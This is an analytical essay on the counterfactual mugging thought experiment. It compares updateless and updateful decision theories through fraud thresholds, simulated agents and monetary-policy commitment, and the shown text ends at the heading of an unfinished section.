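Suppose you receive *h* honest offers a year. In each, somebody tosses a fair coin. On tails, they ask you for $100. On heads, they give you $10,000 if they predict that you would have paid on tails. Their prediction is correct with probability *a*, whether or not you are someone who pays. You also receive *f* fraudulent requests a year from people who tell the same story but would never have given you anything.

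Someone who always pays collects the $10,000 on heads with probability *a*, and so averages 5,000*a* − 50 dollars per honest offer. Someone who always refuses still collects it when the predictor makes a mistake, and averages 5,000(1 − *a*). The payer is therefore ahead by 5,000(2*a* − 1) − 50 per honest offer. Each fraud costs the payer $100 and the refuser nothing, so always paying beats always refusing only if

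*h*[5,000(2*a* − 1) − 50] > 100*f*

Only half of the honest offers lead to a request, because on heads nobody asks you for anything. You therefore receive *h*/2 honest requests and *f* fraudulent ones a year. At the break-even point, honest requests make up a share 1/[100(2*a* − 1)] of the total:

| Predictor's accuracy | Payer's lead per honest offer | Frauds per honest offer at break-even | Honest share of requests at break-even |
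|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4,950 | 49.5 | 1% |
| 90% | $3,950 | 39.5 | 1.25% |
| 75% | $2,450 | 24.5 | 2% |
| 60% | $950 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 51% | $50 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 50.5% | $0 | 0 | 100% |

With a perfect predictor, payers can get up to 99 fraudulent requests for every honest one without losing money on average, because the prize is 100 times what Omega asks for. At 50.5% accuracy, they gain nothing even if every request is honest.

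Newcomb's problem has the same kind of threshold, 50.05% for an EDT agent with the usual prizes. In *When to take one box, when to take two*, Neal calculates that it rises to 55% if the big prize is only ten times the small one. Neal also reports that Nozick expected everybody to take both boxes if the predictor were right 60% of the time, but Neal thinks many people would still take one.

A reader in the 2009 thread *Precommitting to paying Omega* correctly says that even 50.1% accuracy would be enough to justify paying if the payoffs were suitable. With Nesov's payoffs, however, payers lose $40 per honest offer at that accuracy, and the prize would have to exceed $50,000 to make paying worthwhile.

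Payers can also lose to a perfect predictor who chooses when to play. In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, one reader suggests that Omega might foresee how the coin will land, since the calculation only requires that *you* think heads and tails equally likely. Another replies that Omega's decision to make the bet must then not depend on what it foresees. If Omega skips 99 out of every 100 games in which it foresees heads, a payer only breaks even, and if it skips them all, payers never win anything.

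### Accurate about whom?

A predictor's overall accuracy can be misleading, because payers gain from the gap between how often it expects payment from payers and how often it expects payment from refusers. If the predictor has the same accuracy *a* for both groups, that gap is 2*a* − 1. But if 95% of people would refuse, a predictor that always predicts "refuse" is right 95% of the time with a gap of zero. It never hands over the $10,000, so each payer loses an average of $50 per honest offer.

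Even a record that holds for both groups may not apply to you. Neal points out that if a predictor is right 90% of the time, you might reasonably think an unusual trait puts you among the other 10%. That is harder to think if it is right 99.99% of the time. In one of Neal's examples, a new philosophy student used to be a military intelligence officer. A predictor could be right about 99% of philosophy students and have no skill in predicting former intelligence officers.

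Counterfactual precommitters have more reason than most people to doubt that a predictor's record applies to them. Few people hand over $100 because of what they would have received if a coin had landed the other way, so a predictor could build a long and nearly perfect record without ever meeting a precommitter.

People may also be able to fool the predictor. The reader who mentioned 50.1% accuracy thinks he could play Omega with 90% success by looking up what people had written online about Newcomb's paradox. But he admits that anyone who guessed his method could deceive him. In the mugging, such a person would praise paying in public and then keep their $100. They would average $5,000 per honest offer, while a sincere payer would average $4,950, even if the predictor always recognised them. An updateless agent that knew how to do this would also do it, so the case for paying depends on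 a predictor that is hard to deceive.

### Fraud follows the payers

One of Nesov's readers posted a comment as Omega, announced that the coin had landed tails, and asked everybody on the forum for $100. One person replied that he had forgotten to give them enough reason to believe him, and another wrote "I don't believe you."

It was a joke, but it shows how easy it is to make the request. An honest and accurate Omega loses an average of $4,950 per game with a payer, while a fraud gains $100 minus the cost of asking. Honest offers are therefore limited by how much money someone is willing to give away, but fraudulent ones can multiply as long as they are profitable.

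The number of frauds also depends on how easy it is to find payers. Suppose a request costs $1 to send. A fraud who writes to people at random profits only if more than one in a hundred pay. A fraud with a list of known payers makes a $99 profit on each letter. So *f* should rise once people know who pays.

For example, if prediction is perfect, someone who receives one honest offer and ten fraudulent ones a year gains $4,950 − $1,000 = $3,950 by always paying. If their reputation for paying raises the number of frauds to 100, they lose $5,050. An agent that treats *f* as fixed when it chooses its policy will overvalue paying. An updateless agent should use the amount of fraud it would face as a known payer, because its policy helps determine that amount.

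### Paying only on good evidence

People take these losses if they pay anyone who tells the story. Nesov rejects that rule in the same thread, where he tells a critic that you commit to giving $100 only in the exact situation he described, where you know Omega is honest, and not to anyone who asks.

An updateless agent can follow the narrower rule without changing its decision theory because, as Soares and Fallenstein note, the best policy usually responds to what the agent observes. The agent can refuse to pay after a letter from a stranger and pay after seeing a documented history of payouts, since these are different observations.

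Suppose you still receive one honest offer and 100 frauds a year, but you have a check that passes every honest request and only one fraud in 20. If you pay only the requests that pass, you pay five frauds and end the year $4,450 ahead of someone who refuses. The 1% threshold now applies to the requests that pass the check.

The check has to be expensive to fake. If a fraudster can forge a convincing record for $20, a $100 payment still leaves a profit, and soon most of the requests that pass will be fraudulent. Even a forgery that costs thousands of dollars could be profitable if the fraudster uses it on enough people.

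You would also need a lot of evidence to justify paying. If you think that one such request in a billion is honest, you need evidence about ten million times more likely to come with an honest request than with a fraudulent one to raise the probability of honesty even to 1%. When one of Nesov's readers imagined an Omega who asks for 15 murders instead of $100, another answered that you would more likely have gone insane than received such an offer. A third pointed out that you would also more likely have gone insane than met Omega at all.

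In practice, a careful counterfactual precommitter would probably turn down every stranger who told this story, and so would earn the same as an updateful agent. False claims therefore aren't evidence that careful precommitters lose money, though they leave little chance of gaining any.

### Is this defence too convenient?

A critic may object that it is hard to see what loss could count against the theory. Whenever a payer loses money, a defender can say that the payer had too little evidence or the wrong prior, and that the theory never recommended paying.

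The thread *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* contains a version of this complaint about updateless decision theory (UDT). The original poster doubts that anyone knows enough to say which policy UDT would choose from a realistic prior, and so doubts that the theory is useful. One reply repeats the usual defence of Nesov's stipulations, that a thought experiment should exclude stray possibilities to test one feature of a theory. But that doesn't show how UDT would perform without the stipulations.

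Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue more broadly in *Winning isn't enough* that "winning" gives very little guidance, because on some readings a very wide range of beliefs and decisions counts as rational. They say that to narrow the range, we also need principles that don't rest on practical success, such as a preference for simple hypotheses.

Defenders can fairly reply that every theory of choice under uncertainty depends on the agent's probabilities. In the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one reader imagines an ordinary updating agent who is convinced that a god rewards people after death for avoiding apples. This agent will never eat an apple, but nobody thinks this refutes updating.

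Defenders can also make the defence testable by fixing the prior and the policy before looking at the results. For example, they could claim that people who pay when a request passes this check will earn more than people who refuse. Anyone who could measure *h*, *f* and *a* for the requests that pass could test that claim. But "choose the policy that is best by your prior" is advice, so losing money can't show that it is false. Defenders can fall back on this advice, but they can't then promise that people who follow it will end up richer.

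### Possibilities the agent left out

Someone who had never heard of fraud might adopt the policy of paying everyone who tells Omega's story, and it would be the best policy by their prior. Demski and Garrabrant warn about this lack of foresight in "Embedded Agency". No agent smaller than the world it lives in can avoid it completely.

Updating agents have the same problem in a milder form. Demski and Garrabrant explain that if an agent updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, its predictions can be worse than those of any hypothesis in its prior by only a limited amount, however long it keeps updating. The limit depends on how much weight the agent gave that hypothesis at the start. If the truth isn't in the prior, the agent's probabilities may swing back and forth forever, and it may never work out what causes what.

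Updating doesn't guarantee that an agent will recover from a bad start. According to *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, an agent choosing among a countable set of hypotheses will almost surely converge on the truth if the set includes it, but may otherwise stay wrong forever. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) studies agents who start with mistaken ideas about cause and effect and revise them as they see the results of their actions. Even after infinitely many interactions, their beliefs may still be wrong.

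Another problem for updateless agents is that possibilities they have already ruled out can still influence them. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes an agent whose prior gives a 50% chance of ending up on Earth and a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to behave like an updateful agent. The agent ends up on Earth and meets Omega. If the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950, the agent refuses to pay Omega, even though it knows it will never meet the lizards.

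A commenter objects that the problem matters only if lizards who reward some act outweigh lizards who punish it. The essay's author concedes overstating the problem, but still expects that imaginary alternatives would often influence an updateless agent with a broad prior more than its knowledge of its own situation would.

### A prior that loses money every week

In a modified version of the weekly payments example from the same essay, a false prior keeps costing an updateless agent money after an updateful agent has stopped losing it.

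Suppose a foundation draws one ball from an urn for each participant. If your ball is black, the foundation asks you for $100 every week. If it is white, the foundation gives you $10,000 each week that it correctly predicts you would have paid if the ball had been black. You think black and white are equally likely, but only one person in 1,000 gets a white ball.

You first have to decide whether to hand over $100, before the foundation shows you the ball's colour. The foundation keeps the $100 if the ball is black and returns it along with the $10,000 if the ball is white.

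An updateful agent with this false prior expects to gain $4,950 in the first week, so it pays. It then nearly always sees a black ball and stops paying. An updateless agent with the same prior sees the same black ball but keeps paying, because the policy is still worth $4,950 a week under its prior.

Across everyone who takes part, both kinds of agent actually lose an average of $89.90 in the first week (0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90). After that, the updateful agents average zero, while the updateless agents lose an average of another $89.90 every week. After a year, the updateless agents are down an average of $4,674.80, although they expected to gain $257,400 based on their prior.

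This is a systematic loss, because the average includes the lucky few with white balls. It is also a fair comparison, since both kinds of agent start with the same mistake. But it depends on several assumptions:

- The foundation draws only once per person. Suppose it drew a new ball every week, and the agent's prior gave equal weight to a fair urn and to one that yields a white ball once in 1,000 draws. If the agent saw nothing but black balls, its best policy would be to pay six times and then stop, at a cost of $600. Updateless agents can learn from a series of draws, but one draw gives them nothing more to learn from.
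- The agent never finds a reason to change its prior, even though it starts out wrong by a factor of 500. Paying would break even if about one ball in 101 were white.
- The updateful agent recovers because the black ball rules out the $10,000. It need not ever discover that white balls are rare.
- A foundation exists that can predict people accurately and is prepared to give them $10,000 a week. Nobody has found one, so the case does badly on realism.

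The lopsided stakes also protect the payer to some extent. Suppose you meet many foundations like this, and your even odds are right for some of them, while for the rest only one ball in 1,000 is white. Ignoring the first week, a policy of paying comes out ahead if your odds are right for more than about 1.8% of them. That threshold is easy to meet when the cases are a random sample, but it may be hard to meet when the people who tell you about the urn choose the story because it will sound like an even bet.

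### Letting the agent revise its prior

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose a remedy for agents that failed to foresee a possibility. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the new possibility and sticks to its plan. An open-minded one works out what prior it *should* have started with, given everything it can now conceive of, and switches to the best policy under that prior. This differs from updating, because an open-minded agent facing Omega still gives heads a probability of 50% after seeing tails, unless it decides that 50% was the wrong prior.

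The remedy works well for the person who had never heard of fraud. Once they think of it, they add it to their prior and no longer pay everyone who asks. But they have to decide how much weight to give it. Under one popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, they keep the relative probabilities of the possibilities they already had in mind, so honest heads and honest tails stay equally likely. As Macé and colleagues note, the rule doesn't directly constrain the probability of the new possibility, which determines whether honest requests reach the 1% threshold. They also report that some philosophers think the rule fails in general. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, says that philosophers have no satisfactory account of how to revise beliefs in such cases.

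An agent could instead set aside some probability from the start for "something I haven't thought of". A reply in the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness* agrees that this would prevent some bad commitments. But the agent would still have to decide what to do once it learned what that something was.

Open-mindedness can also be exploited. Macé and colleagues illustrate this with Chicken, a game in which each player can dare or swerve. Alice plays against a predictor who moves first but foresees her policy. She scores 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if both dare. At first she assumes he is sensible and will swerve if he foresees that she will dare whatever he does, so she plans to always dare.

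Then he dares anyway, and it occurs to her that he might be crazy and dare no matter what. If she is closed-minded, she dares too and scores −10. If she is open-minded, she adds crazy predictors to her prior and reconsiders her policy. Her expected score is −10 times the probability that he is crazy if she always dares, and −1 if she swerves when he dares, so she swerves if that probability is above 10%.

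A sensible predictor who foresees this will dare on purpose, to put the thought into her head. Alice then scores −1 against him, while a closed-minded player would have scored 0. But if half of all predictors are crazy, Alice averages −1 and a closed-minded player averages −5. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. They prefer the second, which has the higher average score in this example.

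None of this helps the agent with the black ball if it sees nothing wrong with its original prior. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* suggests a rule that would help, called Eventual Learning, which has agents eventually act as though they had updated. The agent always follows the policy that is best by the beliefs it held at some earlier date, and that date keeps moving forward. With a delay of ten weeks, the agent would keep paying for about ten weeks after seeing the black ball, losing about $1,000, and then stop. If the foundation drew a new ball every week, the agent's ten-week-old beliefs wouldn't include the latest draw, so it could still pay whenever the odds justified it.

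The drawback is that people with white balls would also stop receiving their $10,000 after about ten weeks. An imaginary critic in the essay objects that an agent who trusts its prior would want to bind itself never to learn in this way. The author answers that a reason drawn from the prior isn't necessarily a good one. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complex environments, partly because they get trapped in their priors.

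The essay also sketches a compromise modelled as a bargain between the two branches. Suppose you have $500, and Omega will ask you for $100 five times because of a single toss. You maximise the *product* of your final wealth on heads and on tails, rather than the average. You then do best by paying twice, which leaves you with $300 on tails and $20,500 on heads. If you maximised the average, you would pay all five times and have nothing left on tails.

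## Simulated agents and calibrated economic models

Few people have tested decision theories by programming agents to follow them and counting what the agents earn. None of their experiments includes Omega's offer, but some of the results apply to it. Monetary policy provides more evidence. Some economists advise central banks to act as if they had made a promise long ago, and others have calculated the losses from doing so.

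### Decision theories that compete to reproduce

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulates agents that play games, where the higher earners leave more copies of themselves. In one of the games, the prisoner's dilemma, two agents who cooperate get 7 points each, and two who defect get 4 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1.

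The population starts with 10,000 agents, divided equally among defectors, cooperators and FDT agents. The defectors stand in for CDT agents, because CDT recommends defecting in a one-off game. In each generation, the program pairs agents at random 100 times. It then copies 1% of the agents, favouring high earners, and deletes another 1%, mostly low earners. It also gives 0.1% of the agents a new type at random.

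Before choosing, each agent receives a signal of its opponent's type that is right 90% of the time. An FDT agent reasons that another FDT agent with the same signal will choose as it does, so it cooperates if the signal is "FDT" and defects otherwise. In the first generation, FDT agents average 6.8 points, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. FDT agents later dominate the population.

FDT agents need to recognise each other fairly well. If the signal is right 60% of the time or less, they always defect and do no better than CDT agents, but at about 65% they eventually take over. They also take over when 90% of the population starts as CDT agents, as long as random changes of type keep adding new FDT agents. Without those changes, the population stays at about 90% CDT agents.

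Topper's second game is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who is right 99% of the time. FDT agents leave the smaller prize behind and average 9,910, while CDT agents average 1,100, so FDT spreads very quickly. With these prizes, leaving the 1,000 is the better policy if the predictor is right more than about 53% of the time. In six more runs with random prizes and random accuracies above 50%, FDT quickly took over in three, and the least accurate predictor in those three was right 69% of the time. When the predictor isn't accurate enough to make leaving the smaller prize worthwhile, FDT agents also take both boxes, and the two types tie.

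In the last game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, aiming for two thirds of the average. With equal numbers of random guessers, CDT agents and FDT agents, the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly right, and the CDT agents guess 23.68. The population settles at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. But the CDT agents miss because Topper programmed them to ignore one another when they estimate the average, which Topper admits is "perhaps rather shallow".

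Much of FDT's success in the other games also comes from Topper's design choices. FDT agents assume that they will make the same choice when they get the same signal, and the program is written so that they do. They also know how accurate the signals and predictors are, and they behave like CDT agents whenever that would earn more.

None of these games has the form of the counterfactual mugging. When an FDT agent cooperates, its partner usually cooperates in the same round. An agent that leaves the 1,000 gets 10,000, and Topper treats this game as equivalent to Parfit's Hitchhiker. In both games, the agent that makes the sacrifice normally gains in the situation it is actually in.

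Omega could be added to the program, but the earlier break-even calculation already gives the result. Payers would become more common if Omega was right more than 50.5% of the time about both payers and refusers, and less common otherwise.

Simulations would be more informative if the predictors had to compete for survival too. An honest Omega loses money on payers, while a fraud profits from them, so the frauds would take over and payers would start to lose money.

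### Programs that learn by trial and error

Topper's agents are given the rules of their games. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study programs that must learn by trial and error which acts earn the most. Each program keeps an estimate of what each act earns, usually takes the act with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries the others.

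In their version of Newcomb's problem, the open box always holds 5. The predictor knows how likely the learner is to take only the closed box, and puts 10 in that box with the same probability. A learner that always takes only the closed box earns 10 a round, and one that always takes both earns 5.

Suppose the learner has been taking one box nearly every time. When it tries both, it gets 15 instead of 10, so it takes both more often. The predictor then fills the closed box less often, but taking both still earns 5 more than taking one, whatever is inside. The learner ends up taking both boxes every time and earning 5.

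Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a learner of this kind settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that each act it recommends is the best act for someone who already has that policy. Always taking one box is not ratifiable, because someone known to do so could earn 5 more by taking both.

The best policy is sometimes ratifiable. In one version of the story about Death, you get 10 for avoiding him, 5 for meeting him in Aleppo and nothing for meeting him in Damascus. Death predicts how likely you are to go to each city. The best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and simulated learners reliably found it if they reduced their experimentation slowly enough. The learners never settled on a policy in other games, including a form of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent copies the learner's probabilities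 and a loss is ten times as large as a win.

Bell and colleagues' theorem covers a version of the mugging in which Omega tosses a new coin every round, though they don't test any version. On tails, paying always earns $100 less than refusing, so only refusing is ratifiable. If the learner settles on a policy, it will refuse and average $0 a round, although a policy of paying would average $4,950 with a perfect Omega. The learner has no way to connect its choices on tails with the $10,000 it sometimes receives on heads.

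This would be a loss for choosing act by act, not for counterfactual precommitment. But the learner doesn't represent an updateful person well, because such a person could understand the rules and might pay for the sake of later rounds.

The result also depends on what the predictor forecasts. Bell and colleagues note that Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem if the predictor forecasts each individual act with a fixed accuracy. One-boxing then earns more on average when the predictor is good, and an ordinary learner can discover this. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports a consistent result from an earlier simulation, in which standard learners came to choose the acts with the highest expected utility in both Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma.

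Bell and colleagues think that people often respond to a program's policy in real life, and give self-driving cars as an example. Suppose a company randomly chooses each day whether a car drives carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it chose, so they treat the car the same either way, and careful driving will probably look better. But once everyone knows that these cars always drive carefully, people may cut them off. Press reports and research both describe drivers bullying cautious cars. The company's experiment would miss this disadvantage because it varies the car's behaviour without changing what other drivers expect. Greene's comparison of experiments on Newcomb's problem raises the same difficulty.

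A proper test of counterfactual mugging would need software that works out what an agent would do in a situation it isn't in. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) presents test environments that do this by simulating the learner. Each environment can then respond to the learner's hypothetical behaviour, as Omega does when the coin lands heads.

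### An agent that prepares for the worst

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues tested an infra-Bayesian agent, which doesn't always rely on a single prior. It uses ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them and otherwise judges each policy by the worst result that could follow.

The study includes a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the open box and either $10 or nothing in the closed one. The agent took both boxes when the predictor's accuracy was below 55% and one box when it was above. Neal calculated the same threshold for a prize ten times the smaller one.

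This was a weak test because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no worst case to guard against. It only had to calculate each policy's average payoff and pick the highest, as any updateless agent would.

The agent's method of updating is more relevant to Omega. When an observation rules out a branch, an ordinary agent drops that branch from its calculations, but the infra-Bayesian agent keeps the value it expected there and adds it to its total. On tails, it could still count the $10,000 it would have received on heads, which could give it a reason to pay. The Newcomb experiment doesn't test this, because the agent sees nothing informative before it chooses.

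Another experiment shows how caution can help or hurt when a prior may be wrong. The agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, one that pays out 70% of the time and one that pays out 30%. In risky worlds, the better lever also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, an ordinary agent that thought only 1% were risky typically fell short of the best policy by about 610, compared with about 10 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent fell short by about 40, and an ordinary agent with the right prior by less than 1.

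The same caution would protect an agent from people who falsely claim to be Omega. If the agent can't put a probability on fraud, it will refuse to pay, because the worst result of a policy of paying is to lose $100 and never gain anything. It will also miss the average gain of $4,950 from an honest Omega.

### Why a central bank makes promises

A central bank tries to keep inflation near a target and output near the level the economy can sustain. The output gap is the difference between actual and sustainable output, and it is negative in a slump. The bank can reduce inflation by weakening demand, but this also reduces output.

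Expectations matter because firms don't change their prices all the time. A firm that sets a price today may be stuck with it for several months, so it looks ahead. If it expects other prices to rise slowly, it raises its own by less. The standard model in this literature is

inflation now = β × expected inflation next quarter + κ × output gap + cost shock

where β is slightly below 1 and κ measures how strongly the output gap affects inflation.

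Suppose firms' costs jump for one quarter. The central bank would like to promise to keep the economy a little weak for several quarters afterwards, so that inflation dips below its target. If firms believe this, they raise their prices less right away, and the bank can control inflation with a milder slump.

But once costs are back to normal, the bank can't change the prices firms set earlier, so keeping the economy weak only does harm. If the bank chooses the best policy afresh each quarter, which economists call discretion, it will abandon the plan. Firms can foresee this, so they won't believe the promise. Kydland and Prescott made this problem of time inconsistency famous in 1977. The bank is in much the same position as Parfit's hitchhiker, who can't sincerely promise to pay the driver.

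*How Should Monetary Policy Be Conducted in an Era of Price Stability?* (Woodford, 1999) compares the two policies in this model. The loss, which measures harm, is the squared distance of inflation from its target plus a weighted square of the output gap, with later quarters counting less. The expected loss is 0.84 under discretion and 0.65 if the bank can make a binding promise, about 23% less.

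### Woodford's timeless perspective

A bank that can bind itself still has to decide when its promises begin. If it picks the best plan from today onwards, it will treat the current quarter as an exception. People formed their past expectations before the plan existed, so the bank can exploit those expectations once and promise never to do so again. But if it reconsiders the plan next year, it will have the same reason to make another exception.

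Woodford's "timeless perspective" removes the exception. The bank should adopt "the pattern of behavior to which it would have wished to commit itself" at a date far in the past, taking account of what has happened since (quoted in Dennis 2010, *When is Discretion Superior to Timeless Perspective Policymaking?*). This is nearly word for word the definition of counterfactual precommitment.

In the simple model, the two approaches differ by one term. If λ is the weight on the output gap, the bank aims for these relationships:

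- **Discretion:** inflation = −(λ/κ) × output gap
- **Timeless perspective:** inflation = −(λ/κ) × (output gap − last quarter's output gap)

Inflation here means its distance from target. Unlike discretionary policy, the timeless rule depends on last quarter's output gap, because the bank would have promised to keep inflation down after a slump.

The extra term can make outcomes much worse when a bank has only just adopted the rule. Suppose that, in the benchmark version of the model in Sauer (2010), *Discretion Rather Than Rules?*, output was 2% too low last quarter and there are no new shocks. A discretionary bank would bring output and inflation back to target at once. With Sauer's numbers, a timeless bank would keep output almost 1.9% too low this quarter and quarterly inflation about 0.45 percentage points below target. The output gap would take more than two years to halve.

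The bank would be keeping a promise it never made. If firms had expected it to keep such a promise, they would have raised prices less during the earlier shock. But they didn't expect this, so the bank never got that benefit.

The rule's defenders value its consistency. Giannoni and Woodford (2002) say in *Optimal Interest-Rate Rules* that committing to such a rule need not lead to time-inconsistent policy. They also show that the best rule doesn't depend on the statistical pattern of the shocks. Dennis answers that the bank will still face quarters in which breaking the rule would do less harm than following it. Even so, he reports that Norway's central bank used the idea to prepare its published interest-rate forecasts.

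### When choosing afresh does better

Dennis first compares the policies from a given starting point. In the simple model, with λ at 0.5 and κ at 0.025, the timeless rule does as well as the best possible plan, and 4.3% better than discretion, if there was no output gap last quarter. But if last quarter's gap was larger than about 0.5% in either direction, discretion does better from then on. Dennis concludes that any model with a time-inconsistency problem has starting points from which discretion does better.

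Sauer's benchmark puts less weight on output, with λ at 0.0625, but the timeless rule has the same weakness there. If the economy starts with no gap and no shock, the loss under the timeless rule is about 7% smaller than under discretion. Discretion produces the smaller loss if last quarter's gap was 1.5% and a one-percentage-point cost shock has just hit. Sauer considers these conditions quite realistic, and suggests that a central bank may do harm by switching to the timeless rule when the economy is far from its normal state.

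A second method is to compare long-run averages, which treat all quarters alike and cover the starting points that each policy would itself produce. The timeless rule does much better by this measure. Sauer varies one feature of the economy at a time and finds that discretion wins only at extreme values:

| Feature | Sauer's benchmark | Usual range | Discretion wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| β, how much firms care about next quarter | 0.99 | 0.97 to 1 | Below 0.839 |
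| λ, the weight on the output gap | 0.0625 | 0.01 to 0.25 | Above 5.28 |
| Chance that a firm can't change its price this quarter | 0.872 | 0.73 to 0.91 | Above 0.959 |

Discretion can also do better than the timeless rule when several parameters are at the edge of their usual ranges together, such as a β of 0.97, a λ of 0.25 and a 91% chance that a firm can't change its price. This combination is unusual because a β of 0.97 implies a real interest rate of about 12% a year, while Sauer puts the observed rate in developed economies at about 2%. McCallum and Nelson (2004), in *Timeless Perspectives vs. Discretionary Monetary Policy In Forward-Looking Models*, found that the timeless rule did at least as well as discretion on the long-run average in every case they examined.

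Dennis thinks long-run averages are the wrong measure, because a real bank starts from known conditions and has to go through the transition. But a comparison from one chosen starting point depends heavily on last quarter's gap. As a compromise, Dennis proposes taking the current shock as given and averaging over the past gaps that the timeless rule would typically have produced.

By this measure, discretion can outperform the timeless rule when κ is small and λ is large. When κ is small, the bank has to move output a long way to control inflation. The timeless rule then creates large output gaps, which become burdensome obligations in later quarters. Dennis finds the same pattern in a larger model with investment and sticky wages, although the advantage of discretion may be small.

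### Who chooses the welfare measure?

Dennis and Sauer both set the weight on output separately from the rest of the economy. Petrella, Rossi and Santoro (2013), in *Discretion vs. Timeless Perspective under Model-consistent Stabilization Objectives*, object that the weight should come from the well-being of the households in the model. They derive a welfare measure from household preferences and repeat the comparison, using Dennis's way of averaging over past gaps.

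Their choice of measure removes the advantage of discretion. When prices are stickier, the timeless rule has to create larger slumps to control inflation, which favours discretion. But in their measure, stickier prices also make inflation more harmful relative to a gap in consumption, which favours the timeless rule. The second effect is strong enough that the timeless rule does better than discretion at every degree of stickiness they try. It also does better when they vary people's patience, the persistence of shocks and the amount of competition between firms.

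Petrella and colleagues also model firms that buy materials from each other, which should help discretion. This lowers κ but leaves the weight on inflation unchanged, and it narrows the timeless rule's lead without reversing it. Discretion wins only if they also assume a central banker who cares far more about stabilising consumption than the public does, and then judge the policies by that banker's preferences.

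This is a good answer to the claim that sticky prices alone make discretion better. It doesn't cover a bank that adopts the rule during a slump, because Petrella and colleagues average over past gaps rather than examining particular starting points.

Some other rules also do better than the timeless rule on long-run average. Jensen and McCallum (2002) found one in *The Non-Optimality of Proposed Monetary Policy Rules Under Timeless-Perspective Commitment*. Sauer reports that Blake and several others reached similar results, and that the best rule by this measure is never worse than discretion on average, whatever the features of the economy. Damjanovic, Damjanovic and Nolan (2015) give a general method for finding such policies in *Ordering Policy Rules with an Unconditional Welfare Measure*. Jensen and McCallum (2010) also argue, in *Optimal Continuation versus the Timeless Perspective in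 Monetary Policy*, that a policy that stays the same over time can give better average results than Woodford's rule.

These results are evidence against Woodford's version of the imagined promise, but not against keeping promises in general, because the alternatives are also rules that a bank must follow when it would rather not. So the results don't favour discretion, where the bank chooses afresh each quarter. Sauer adds that even the rule with the best long-run average can do worse than discretion from a bad enough starting point.

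### How close is this to paying Omega?

A bank that adopts the timeless rule in a slump is much like someone who faces Omega after tails. It accepts a loss because it would once have wanted to promise to do so, even though it never received the benefit the promise would have brought.

Unlike Omega's victim, however, the bank can commit from today onward, if it can bind itself at all, and leave out promises it never made. From any given starting point, this does at least as well as the timeless rule and usually better. Soares and Fallenstein's self-rewriting agent likewise prepares for future predictors but refuses to pay in a game that has already begun.

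The bank will also face new cost shocks, and each time it will gain if firms expect it to keep inflation down afterwards. Once the rule has been in force for a while, the bank is like a hitchhiker who is rescued repeatedly and pays the driver every time. Most of the timeless rule's long-run advantage therefore comes from keeping promises that have already helped the bank, which is a good reason to pay the driver but provides little support for paying Omega.

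The loss from starting the rule in a slump resembles Omega's $100. How much it counts depends on when we start measuring the bank's results. The long-run average describes a bank that has always followed the rule, so whenever it has to prolong a slump, it has already benefited from lower expected inflation. A bank that has just adopted the rule takes the same loss without that benefit. By the long-run average, counterfactual precommitment doesn't systematically do worse than discretion at ordinary parameter values, but a bank that starts in a slump can still expect to do worse from that day on.

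Both calculations assume that firms believe the bank as soon as it announces its policy. In practice, firms might distrust a bank that allows itself one last exception, and accepting the initial loss could help convince them. But Sauer points out that if firms don't fully believe the bank, sticking to the rule causes even larger losses than the model predicts, because the bank keeps the economy weak without getting the full benefit of lower expected inflation.

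## Everyday bargains that resemble the case

Several people have proposed real-life versions of Omega's offer that are more familiar than those about central banks. They involve insurers, neighbours, card players and truck drivers. In most of them, somebody has to pay after learning that the benefit would have come only if things had gone differently. If a contract, future dealings, reputation or affection already gives that person a reason to pay, an updateful agent would pay too, so the example doesn't test counterfactual precommitment.

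### The insurer who calls in December

Imagine that an insurer you have never dealt with knocks on your door in late December and asks for $1,000. Your house hasn't burned down this year. He says that if he had found out it was going to burn down, he would have given you $300,000, but only if you were willing to give him $1,000 in a year without a fire.

This is the counterfactual mugging with a fire instead of a coin flip. If the insurer predicts perfectly, payers gain money on average when the chance of a fire is above 1 in 301.

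Real insurers collect the premium before anyone knows whether the house will burn, and sign a contract that obliges them to pay if it does. Nobody has to predict what you would do, as Omega does. An updateful agent buys the policy because a fire is still possible, and can consistently refuse to pay Omega.

Defenders of the comparison reply that you can't buy insurance only for the years when your house burns down, just as you can't be a payer only when the coin lands heads. One of them imagines a man with no policy who loses his house and then offers an insurer a month's premium, too late to be covered. Both bargains offer a payout only to people who would also pay when they get nothing back, but insurance enforces this with a contract, whereas Omega relies only on its prediction.

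They also point out that people don't regret their insurance after a safe year, but being content with a past payment is different from making a new one. Someone who went uninsured and had no fire would see no reason to send an insurer $1,000 in December.

Insurance also shows why accepting less money on average needn't be a mistake. An insurer has to cover its costs, so its customers normally pay in more than they get back. They buy insurance anyway because losing a house would harm them more than paying many small premiums.

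### A losing lottery ticket

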